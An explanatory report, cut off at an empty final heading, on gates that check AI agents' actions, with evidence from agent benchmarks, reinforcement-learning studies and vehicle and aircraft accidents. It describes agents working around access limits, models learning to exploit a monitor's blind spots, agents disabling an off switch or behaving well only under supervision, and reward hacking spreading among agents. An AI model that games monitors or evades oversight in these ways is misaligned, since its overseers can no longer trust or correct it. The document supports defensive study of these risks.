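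The gates helped because the airline's tools don't enforce its policy. If an agent tries to cancel a booking against the policy, the tool cancels it anyway and reports no error. The agent may then tell the customer that all is well, but the database is wrong and the task has failed. Without gates, 78 per cent of the failures were silent in this way. A block keeps the database intact, so the agent still has a chance to succeed.

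Sometimes an agent needs little more than the block to handle a task correctly. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates passed this task in all 16 runs, and agents without them passed at most once in 16.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Reddy and colleagues approximate the overall gain as

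gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate blocks something × gain on those tasks

The gates blocked at least one action in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points. This accounts for 10 points of the overall 12.4-point gain. The other 2.4 points came from tasks where no gate intervened, and may be due to chance.

This also helps explain why Sankar and colleagues saw no gain. Without a gate, their agents made forbidden changes in at least 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2 per cent, so there may have been few failures that a gate could prevent. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested blocked something in a third of runs. A gate should therefore raise task success if the agent often proposes forbidden changes, the tools would carry them out, and those changes would make the task fail.

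A gate adds little if the tools already refuse forbidden actions. On eight of the benchmark's shop tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules, success fell from 62.5 per cent without gates to 57.8 per cent with them. The drop could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected requests.

A gate can reduce task success much more if it forbids actions the task requires. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let agents read data but not change it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. On the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, it stayed at about 75 per cent.

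The gain Reddy and colleagues found may not carry over to other kinds of work. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks governed by that policy. Nearly all the gain came from the gate on cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its blocks. A gate on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but they ran that test only once, and the true gain could be close to zero.

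### The finding that 94 per cent of blocks left under 5 per cent of tasks safe

The August survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study in which a gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to agents finding other unsafe routes.

The result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. In the gated version, the same model planned each step, proposed the action and judged it. A task counted as a safe success only if the final database was correct and the agent had broken no safety rules along the way.

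| Model and tasks | Success without gate | Safe success without gate | Success with gate | Safe success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the gate, so the gate can't have caused the low figures, but it didn't improve them much either. The 94 per cent figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks.

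The results also give little support to the idea that blocks drove agents to new unsafe routes. On the shop tasks, the most common violation by far was using invented customer or order details. The audit found this in about 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs, but the model did it without a gate too. Sah and colleagues say that a judge reading text struggles to check where an identifier came from, and they propose using code to reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. The gate probably missed much of what the audit counted as unsafe.

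They report that agents seldom completed a task after a block, with rates from 21 per cent on airline tasks down to nearly zero on shop tasks. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the near-zero figure for safety blocks rests on only three cases, and the agents failed most tasks even without a block. Across all the gated runs, they completed 18.7 per cent of tasks when the gate had rejected something and no tool had failed, compared with 21.3 per cent when there was neither a rejection nor a tool failure.

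The gated version used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because of the added planning step. Dantas and colleagues say the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. The finding is good evidence that a high block rate doesn't make an agent's finished work safe, but weak evidence about how agents respond to a block.

### How coding agents respond when access is refused

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger agents, with the operating system enforcing limits rather than a judge assessing their actions. They gave 12 combinations of model and coding software 89 programming tasks, first without limits and then with them. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved websites, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. The agents weren't told about the limits and saw only ordinary errors, such as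 a refused connection, when they hit one.

Seven tasks became impossible under these limits. This table shows how runs ended on the other 82.

| Outcome | No limits | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. About 59 per cent of the extra failures were runs that timed out, and 37 per cent were wrong solutions. Agents that hit the network limit hit it 10.5 times per run on average, compared with 1.4 times for the limit on administrator rights.

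Davidovich and colleagues ran one of the agents 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the limits, to find out what the agents were doing. With the limits, the median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. They attribute 97 per cent of the increase to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it normally. The success rate stayed at 84 per cent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other.

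Success dropped from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent on the 32 tasks where the limits blocked the standard solution, and barely changed on the other 50. Before deploying an agent, organisations could therefore run a known solution under a new policy to see which kinds of work the policy is likely to disrupt.

The restrictions also affected models' success rates and costs to different degrees. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21 per cent.

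Building a tool from source is a legitimate response to a blocked download. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the limits, not whether they improved safety. But an agent that keeps looking for ways around a refused connection may do the same after a gate denies its action. The agent can't tell from an ordinary error message whether a fault or a rule stopped it.

### Telling the agent why

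Explaining a denial makes that distinction clear and can show the agent what to do next. In the LeanGuard tests, an explanation consisted of the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| | Bare denials | Explained denials |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

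When denials came with explanations, agents made fewer blocked calls and more often recovered by meeting the missing requirement. The improvement in recovery is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The second-smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried each denied action 1.9 times on average after unexplained denials and 1.4 times after explained ones.

Four of the five models also completed more tasks when denials came with explanations. The largest model completed fewer, falling from 75.9 to 71.2 per cent. But it solved 43 tasks only in the test without explanations, and in 35 of those, its run in the test with explanations contained no denials. The explanations can't have caused those 35 failures, which shows how much results can vary between runs.

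Sankar and colleagues found a recovery rate of 9 per cent, while Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The models differ greatly in ability, and the two studies count different things. Sankar and colleagues count a recovery only if the denied action runs after the agent has met the missing requirement. This excludes cases where the agent rightly gives up a forbidden refund or solves the problem in another way. Coding also tends to offer more alternatives than customer service, where a rule may forbid what the customer wants.

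OpenAI's figure comes from its own staff's use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how they judged a solution acceptable, which matters because an agent that finishes its task after a denial may have found either a safer method or an equally harmful one that the reviewer missed.

A gate could go further and suggest a corrected action. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded denials after the tests ended. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to a wrong value in the request. For 88 of these, a program found a corrected version and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

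The agents never received these suggestions. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them, compared with only 7 of the other 66 cases. That is encouraging, but agents that find the right correction may be more capable or have easier tasks, so a suggestion might help less than this comparison implies.

### When the gate should stop the agent

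Some agents don't recover even when the gate repeatedly gives a reason for blocking them. In one airline task described by Reddy and colleagues, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. In tests by Sah and colleagues, more than 95 per cent of 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections ended after a single rejection. But in 28 episodes the gate rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those episodes succeeded. Allowing more retries would have done little to help these models.

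Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how many denials their coding agents can receive.

| Product | Denials in a row | Other limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session | The user approves actions by hand |
| Codex | 3 | 10 in the last 50 reviews | The current turn ends |

Below these limits, the agent can keep looking for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic points out that this makes false blocks tolerable, because each one usually leads to a single retry rather than ending the session.

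The limits matter for safety because every retry is another chance for the gate to miss a dangerous action. Suppose an agent keeps proposing versions of a dangerous action, and the gate misses each one independently with a probability of 17 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is 17 per cent after one attempt, 43 per cent after three, 84 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after twenty. Real misses are probably not independent, but a limit of three denials in a row still protects much better than a limit of twenty in total. The total limit is for agents whose denials are spread out.

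False blocks count towards the limits too. At the 0.4 per cent rate Anthropic measured, an agent would get 20 false blocks after the classifier had checked about 5,000 harmless actions. Few sessions are that long, but one that runs for days could reach the limit even if the agent did nothing wrong.

When Claude Code returns to manual approval, the user has to catch dangerous commands, and Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 per cent of the ones they saw. However, a user who knows that the gate has just blocked three actions in a row may read the next prompt more carefully. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, nobody can approve its actions, so it ends the process.

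## Does a gate encourage the model to depend on it or work around it?

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earned reward. If a gate is active during training, its blocks and corrections affect the reward and so help shape the model's habits. A gate added only at deployment doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). The model can still adapt within a task, for example by retrying a blocked action in another form, but that adaptation normally ends with the session unless the developer later trains the model on a recording of it.

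### How reward can teach a model to lean on the gate

Suppose the reward in training depends only on finishing a job quickly. A careful route gets a reward of 7, and an unsafe shortcut gets 10. If the gate blocks the shortcut, it substitutes a safe fallback action that gets 8.

With a perfect gate, the shortcut never runs. But proposing it earns a reward of 8, more than the careful route earns, so the model learns to propose the shortcut every time and let the gate correct it. This does no harm until someone switches the gate off, as some users do when they get tired of prompts, and the model then takes the shortcut on every job.

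Designers can subtract a penalty c whenever the gate blocks something. A blocked shortcut then pays 8 − c, so with a perfect gate any penalty above 1 makes the careful route the better choice. If the gate misses a share m of shortcuts, proposing one pays on average

10m + (1 − m)(8 − c)

which is less than 7 only if

c > (1 + 2m)/(1 − m)

| Miss rate | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
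| 17% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 3 |
| 70% | 8 |
| 90% | 28 |

An average miss rate can mislead the designer. A penalty of 4 is enough for a gate that misses 40 per cent of all shortcuts. But suppose the gate misses 90 per cent of one kind. The expected reward for proposing that kind is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.4, so the model learns to prefer it. Penalising only the proposals that the gate detects can therefore encourage the ones it misses, and the gate's miss rate then rises during training even though the gate hasn't changed.

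A very large penalty doesn't always solve this, because gates also flag harmless actions. If the gate penalises the careful route 5 per cent of the time, the penalty needed against the 90 per cent blind spot doubles from 28 to 56. At 10 per cent, no penalty is large enough, because the gate then penalises the careful route as often as the shortcut.

Experiments on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, show the same problem. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained it on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. A monitor checked each finished answer and penalized any cheating it detected. This created the same incentive as a gate, although the monitor didn't block anything. With both of the realistic monitors they tried first, most training runs still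 ended in cheating, because the model learned to write answers that the monitor misjudged.

They then tried artificial monitors that had the correct verdict but reversed it at random. Those that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time worked at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit. With the 90 per cent monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

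Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. They also found that adding easier problems reduced cheating. This fits the shortcut example, since a model that can often solve the problem gets more reward from the careful route. In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, some of their redesigned monitors reduced cheating to its level before training.

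### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that avoid them

Training can also teach a model to avoid situations in which someone might override it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

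They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property under certain conditions, and that another algorithm, Sarsa, needs only a small change to gain it. Both estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next, reduced by a discount factor γ:

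Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action that ran

If a person replaces the next action with a worse one, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led there, but Q-learning doesn't. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so the interruptions can't be certain from the start. The proof also doesn't extend directly to groups of learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent may also learn from other agents' interruptions.

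Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this theory to cover any gate that changes actions. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes that the chosen action is the one that runs. They replace this assumption with a function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a runs in state s if the learner follows policy π (its rule for choosing actions). The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a gate that first tests how the agent would behave in another situation.

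In a small test of this kind of gate, an agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one. In either, it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward to get 1 extra point. If it chooses the real job, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job, with a penalty of 3 points. An agent that chooses the real job and works honestly in both settings gets 2 points.

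| Algorithm | Job chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real job | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa, which uses the next action that the policy would choose | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa, which uses the next action that ran | Simulated | Exploits | Not chosen | 1 |
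| Evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn most | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 3 |

The rewards do not account for a 10 per cent chance that the environment sends the agent to the other job. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the override. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it avoids the supervised job. Evolution strategies adapt fully to the override, and the resulting agent behaves well only where the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be the most desirable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

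The same split appeared in a test with an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone. But in another test, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward and then made many of its later moves random. These two learned to drink it, because they ignore changes to their actions whatever the cause.

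An algorithm that ignores overrides won't necessarily learn to make safe proposals. In the shortcut example, Q-learning credits each reward to the action that ran. A penalty for a block would therefore lower the estimated value of the fallback action and leave that of the shortcut unchanged. After the gate had failed to block the shortcut a few times, the model would have learned that the shortcut brings a reward of 10, and it would keep proposing it.

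Developers usually train language models with methods that attribute whatever reward follows to the model's own output. Models trained this way should therefore adapt to a gate, as evolution strategies did in the experiments. This is an inference, since none of the four algorithms tested was of this kind.

### The experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested directly whether agents come to depend on a gate. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in a simulation. They used four kinds of gate, namely Simplex and the smallest-correction filter, each in an explicit and an implicit version. There were five training set-ups:

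- No gate and no penalty.
- No gate, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit.
- A gate and no penalty.
- A gate, with a penalty whenever it intervenes.
- A gate, with training data that record the action the gate ran in place of the one the agent proposed.

Only the last three train the agent with the gate active. Hamilton and colleagues tested each combination with ten random seeds (different random starting points), then ran each trained agent 100 times with the gate and 100 times without it. A large drop in success without the gate indicates dependence.

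This table shows agents trained through an implicit Simplex gate with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with gate | Success without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
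| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, removing the gate cut success by 58 percentage points for agents trained without a penalty and by 27 points for those trained with one. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the gate as with it. Even in the groups with large drops, some seeds produced agents that didn't depend on the gate, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, the other learning algorithm they tried.

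Judged by success rate, the explicit Simplex gate seemed to cause no dependence in two-dimensional docking. Agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the gate and 83 per cent without it. But an agent can break the speed limits that the gate enforces and still dock successfully. The next table shows how agents from all five set-ups behaved with the gate off.

| Training | Success without gate | Average steps that broke a limit | Average steps per run |
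|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no penalty | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No gate, penalty | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Gate, no penalty | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Gate, penalty | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Gate, executed action recorded | 0% | 18 | 18 |

Agents trained with a gate but no penalty broke a limit in about two thirds of their steps when they flew without the gate. They could still dock, but they needed the gate to do it safely. The gate probably wasn't the main cause of their speeding, since agents trained with neither a gate nor a penalty also broke a limit in about half of their steps. The reward didn't discourage speeding in either case. A penalty almost eliminated the violations, whether or not training included a gate.

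Recording the executed action in the training data worked worst. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the gate intervened so often that agents trained this way couldn't explore other options. The data also left out the agents' own bad proposals, so they had little chance to learn that those proposals were bad.

They recommend training with a penalty and no gate if crashes do no harm, as in a simulation, and using both a gate and a penalty if training itself has to be safe. They didn't vary the size of the penalty, though the shortcut example suggests it could matter a great deal.

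### When training through the gate helps

Depending on a gate isn't always a fault. In the shortcut example, a model that relies on a perfect gate does no harm and earns 8, compared with 7 for the careful route. If the gate is reliable and will always be there, designers may want a model that works well with it.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with robots. One network learns the task, and another, the gate, learns to make unsafe actions safe with as little correction as possible. The task network trains through the gate and receives only the task reward, with no penalty for interventions. The paper shows that with a perfect gate and ideal training, the pair would earn as much reward as the best policy that is safe without a gate. A learned gate isn't perfect, so this result doesn't guarantee the safety of a real robot.

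They also trained a version in which the task network learned without the gate, which corrected its actions only afterwards.

| Simulated task | Version | Task reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | Trained through the gate | 19.2 | 100% |
| Car driving in a circle | Trained without it | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| Object moving along a line | Trained through the gate | −220.6 | 100% |
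| Object moving along a line | Trained without it | −230.5 | 97.5% |

The car's reward more than halved because the task network had not adapted to the corrections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety fell because this network proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder for the gate to learn. Each average comes from three training runs, and without the gate, the car's reward varied widely between runs. In another simulation, a walking humanoid robot with the gate stayed out of protected areas in 99.95 per cent of runs and earned 97 per cent as much reward as a robot without it.

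These tests kept the gate on, so they don't show how the task networks would behave without it. In the shortcut example, training only on task reward teaches the model to rely on the gate. The method is therefore better suited to a robot whose gate nobody can remove than to a coding agent whose user can switch modes.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a large penalty. Its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small drone, and choose both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computation and communication but are riskier. If the gate predicts that a choice is unsafe, it switches to a backup controller and the shortest possible wait.

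| Machine | Average wait, trained with gate and penalty | Average wait, trained with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Haroon and colleagues removed the gate and the penalty together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A second comparison helps a little. Agents trained with an adjustable penalty in place of the gate chose waits 21 to 52 per cent shorter, and in the worst case broke the safety condition in 35 per cent of steps. But on a more complex drone in three dimensions, the penalty alone worked as well as the gate.

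Under normal conditions, the trained agents rarely needed the gate, which intervened in 0.04 per cent of steps for the best agent on the cart-and-pole task. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30 per cent, interventions rose to 13.9 per cent of steps. An agent can therefore seem not to need its gate in ordinary tests but still need it when conditions change.

### What is known about language-model agents

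None of these studies trained a language-model agent with a gate on its actions and then tested it without the gate. The possibility that such an agent would become dependent on the gate is inferred from simulated machines and from the arithmetic of rewards. The evidence that language models learn to exploit a checker's errors is stronger, but the experiments on Qwen3-4B used a monitor that checked finished answers rather than actions.

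OpenAI gave Codex a separate reviewer partly because an agent trained to finish tasks has reason to get past approvals. Trębacz and colleagues add that the separation makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. A separate reviewer doesn't remove the agent's incentive to game it, so OpenAI watches for attempts to do so and limits repeated denials, partly to discourage those attempts. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often they occur.

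A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might also share its faults. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a given situation, other copies are likely to follow. It recommends always using a different model from the agent as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. This precaution is reasonable, but the argument is based on an incident, not a controlled comparison of reviewers.

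The clearest evidence that models adapt during use comes from agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The weights never changed, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

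In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer, acting as a gate, read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in a shared record, nearly all labelled "rejected". Of these 172 agents, 59 (34 per cent) went on to cheat, whereas agents working alone in a separate experiment had cheated only 7 per cent of the time.

Rejection did reduce cheating compared with approval. When the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record also shows agents a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

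The effect seems to depend on what is in the agent's context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the comparison group's rate.

Google DeepMind saw a similar spread among 100 agents working together on 71 open problems, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). After the group had correctly solved 37 of them, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through a shared library and the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34. Vaid's reviewer, by contrast, rejected nearly every cheat.

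The 34 per cent figure comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks that no honest agent could pass, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. In an experiment without labels, however, a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat cut the number of agents that copied a teammate's cheat from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. A gate for a team of agents could therefore keep the content of blocked actions out of shared records, or attach a clear explanation of the rule they broke.

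## What new failures can the gate itself cause?

A gate can cause harm even when the primary model has proposed nothing dangerous. It can act on a false reading, hold back an urgently needed action, intervene when there is no danger, or choose a fallback that is worse than the action it replaced. Accidents of all four kinds have injured people in aircraft or cars. Far fewer failures have been documented for AI agents so far, and some of the software cases in this section are hypothetical.

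### Acting on false readings

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) seemed dangerously high. MCAS could override the pilots' commands, though it didn't check them one by one as most gates do. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed and killed all 189 people on board. A similar crash in Ethiopia five months later killed 157. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among the causes of the first crash.

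More sensors don't necessarily solve the problem. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three units that measured the angle of attack, and only one was faulty. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, explains how the faulty unit's readings got through.

The flight computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. Taking the middle of the three values is more common, but sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be wrong if the aircraft was slipping sideways. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both for 1.2 seconds and kept using the last good value. They then accepted the next readings without comparing them.

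On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief false spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended. The computers then averaged the true angle of 2.3 degrees with the false one of 50.6 and used the result, about 26. Two protections responded to the apparent danger by moving the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail), one by 4 degrees and the other by 6, and the nose dropped. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

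The ATSB counted at least 110 injured among the 303 passengers, and nine among the 12 crew. The failure was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Certification rules allowed a failure this severe at most once in 10 million hours, so the design had met its target.

A gate on an AI agent also depends on information that can be wrong, such as a record of who owns a file or which database is in live use. In the PostgreSQL tests by Zheng, Long and colleagues, some unsafe writes went through because the guard relied on version numbers that the agents had got wrong. The damage false information can do depends on the gate's powers. A gate that can only refuse actions will block some safe ones and miss some unsafe ones, but one that can also end processes or undo changes can cause harm itself. In a hypothetical case, a gate that ends any process sending secrets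 to an outside address could kill a company's nightly backup because someone had mislabelled the backup server.

### Holding back a needed action

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's software included a gate on its own emergency braking. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the gate applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking too abruptly. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

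| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The car first detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
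| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Even after the second was up, the car didn't brake hard. Its software allowed maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make the collision less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at a full 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, or to about 30 mph with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. The gate's one-second wait therefore made the collision worse, but the software had already lost more than four seconds by failing to predict Herzberg's path.

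Volvo, the car's maker, had also fitted a second gate, an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", as Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary investigation. That left the operator as the main safeguard, but the software did not alert her that the decision was in effect hers. She had been looking down towards the centre console for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact.

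Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as it was allowed to, even when it couldn't avoid a collision, and to keep its record of an object's movement when it reclassified the object.

Something similar could happen with an AI agent. Suppose an agent discovers that an intruder is using a stolen password and proposes to cancel it. Cancelling access to a live system looks risky, so the gate holds the action for approval while the intruder copies the data. The gates described so far mostly assess the harm an action might do. For repairs and emergency measures, they also need to account for the harm that continues if the action doesn't run.

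A block can also interrupt a job halfway. If an agent changes a database's password and the gate then blocks the matching change to the website's settings, the website can no longer reach its database. It would have kept working if the gate had allowed both changes or neither. This case is hypothetical too, but such interruptions could be common. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a harmless job with 20 checked steps has a 7.7 per cent chance of at least one false block, if the blocks are independent. In nearly all of those cases, at least one step has run before the first block.

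A correct block can also cause a failure if it comes partway through a series of actions. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand pods (units that run software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The gate flagged the commands before they ran. Blocking them only after half had run could have left the cluster in a state nobody had planned for.

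In testing, a bug made Reddy and colleagues' shop gates reject corrected requests. A gate can avoid leaving jobs half-finished by checking linked steps together before the first one runs, or by letting the agent work on a copy until the whole change is ready, as Kairos does for files.

### Intervening when there is no danger

Automatic emergency braking is a gate on a human driver, and nearly all new cars in the United States have it. It prevents many crashes, but a car that brakes for no visible reason can be hit from behind.

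Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because their emergency braking could engage earlier than drivers expected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software was "conservatively tuned". Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months, including four about crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind. Those crashes allegedly injured four people. The remedy is new software meant to better match drivers' expectations. Reducing false blocks usually increases misses, and the filing doesn't state whether the new software will prevent fewer collisions.

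Honda's system drew more serious complaints. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of needless emergency braking in two Honda models. The complaints and Honda's own records included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might have been related to the braking. Honda argued that some customers hadn't understood the system's limitations.

These counts can't give a rate of needless braking because drivers report only some incidents and investigators can't always confirm the cause. The counts also leave out the crashes that the braking systems prevented, so they don't show whether the cars would be safer without those systems.

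The best-known complaints about "phantom braking" concern Teslas that slowed down while adaptive cruise control was on, so the fault lay with the system driving the car, not with a gate. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation in June, covers reports about some 25,900 cars. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. The regulator identified no collisions and judged the hazard low, but said closing the case didn't rule out a defect.

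On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a stricter automatic emergency braking standard that requires the brakes to engage at up to 90 mph. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. At higher speeds, a system has to decide from further away, where it is harder to tell a real obstacle from a false one.

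### A fallback that makes things worse

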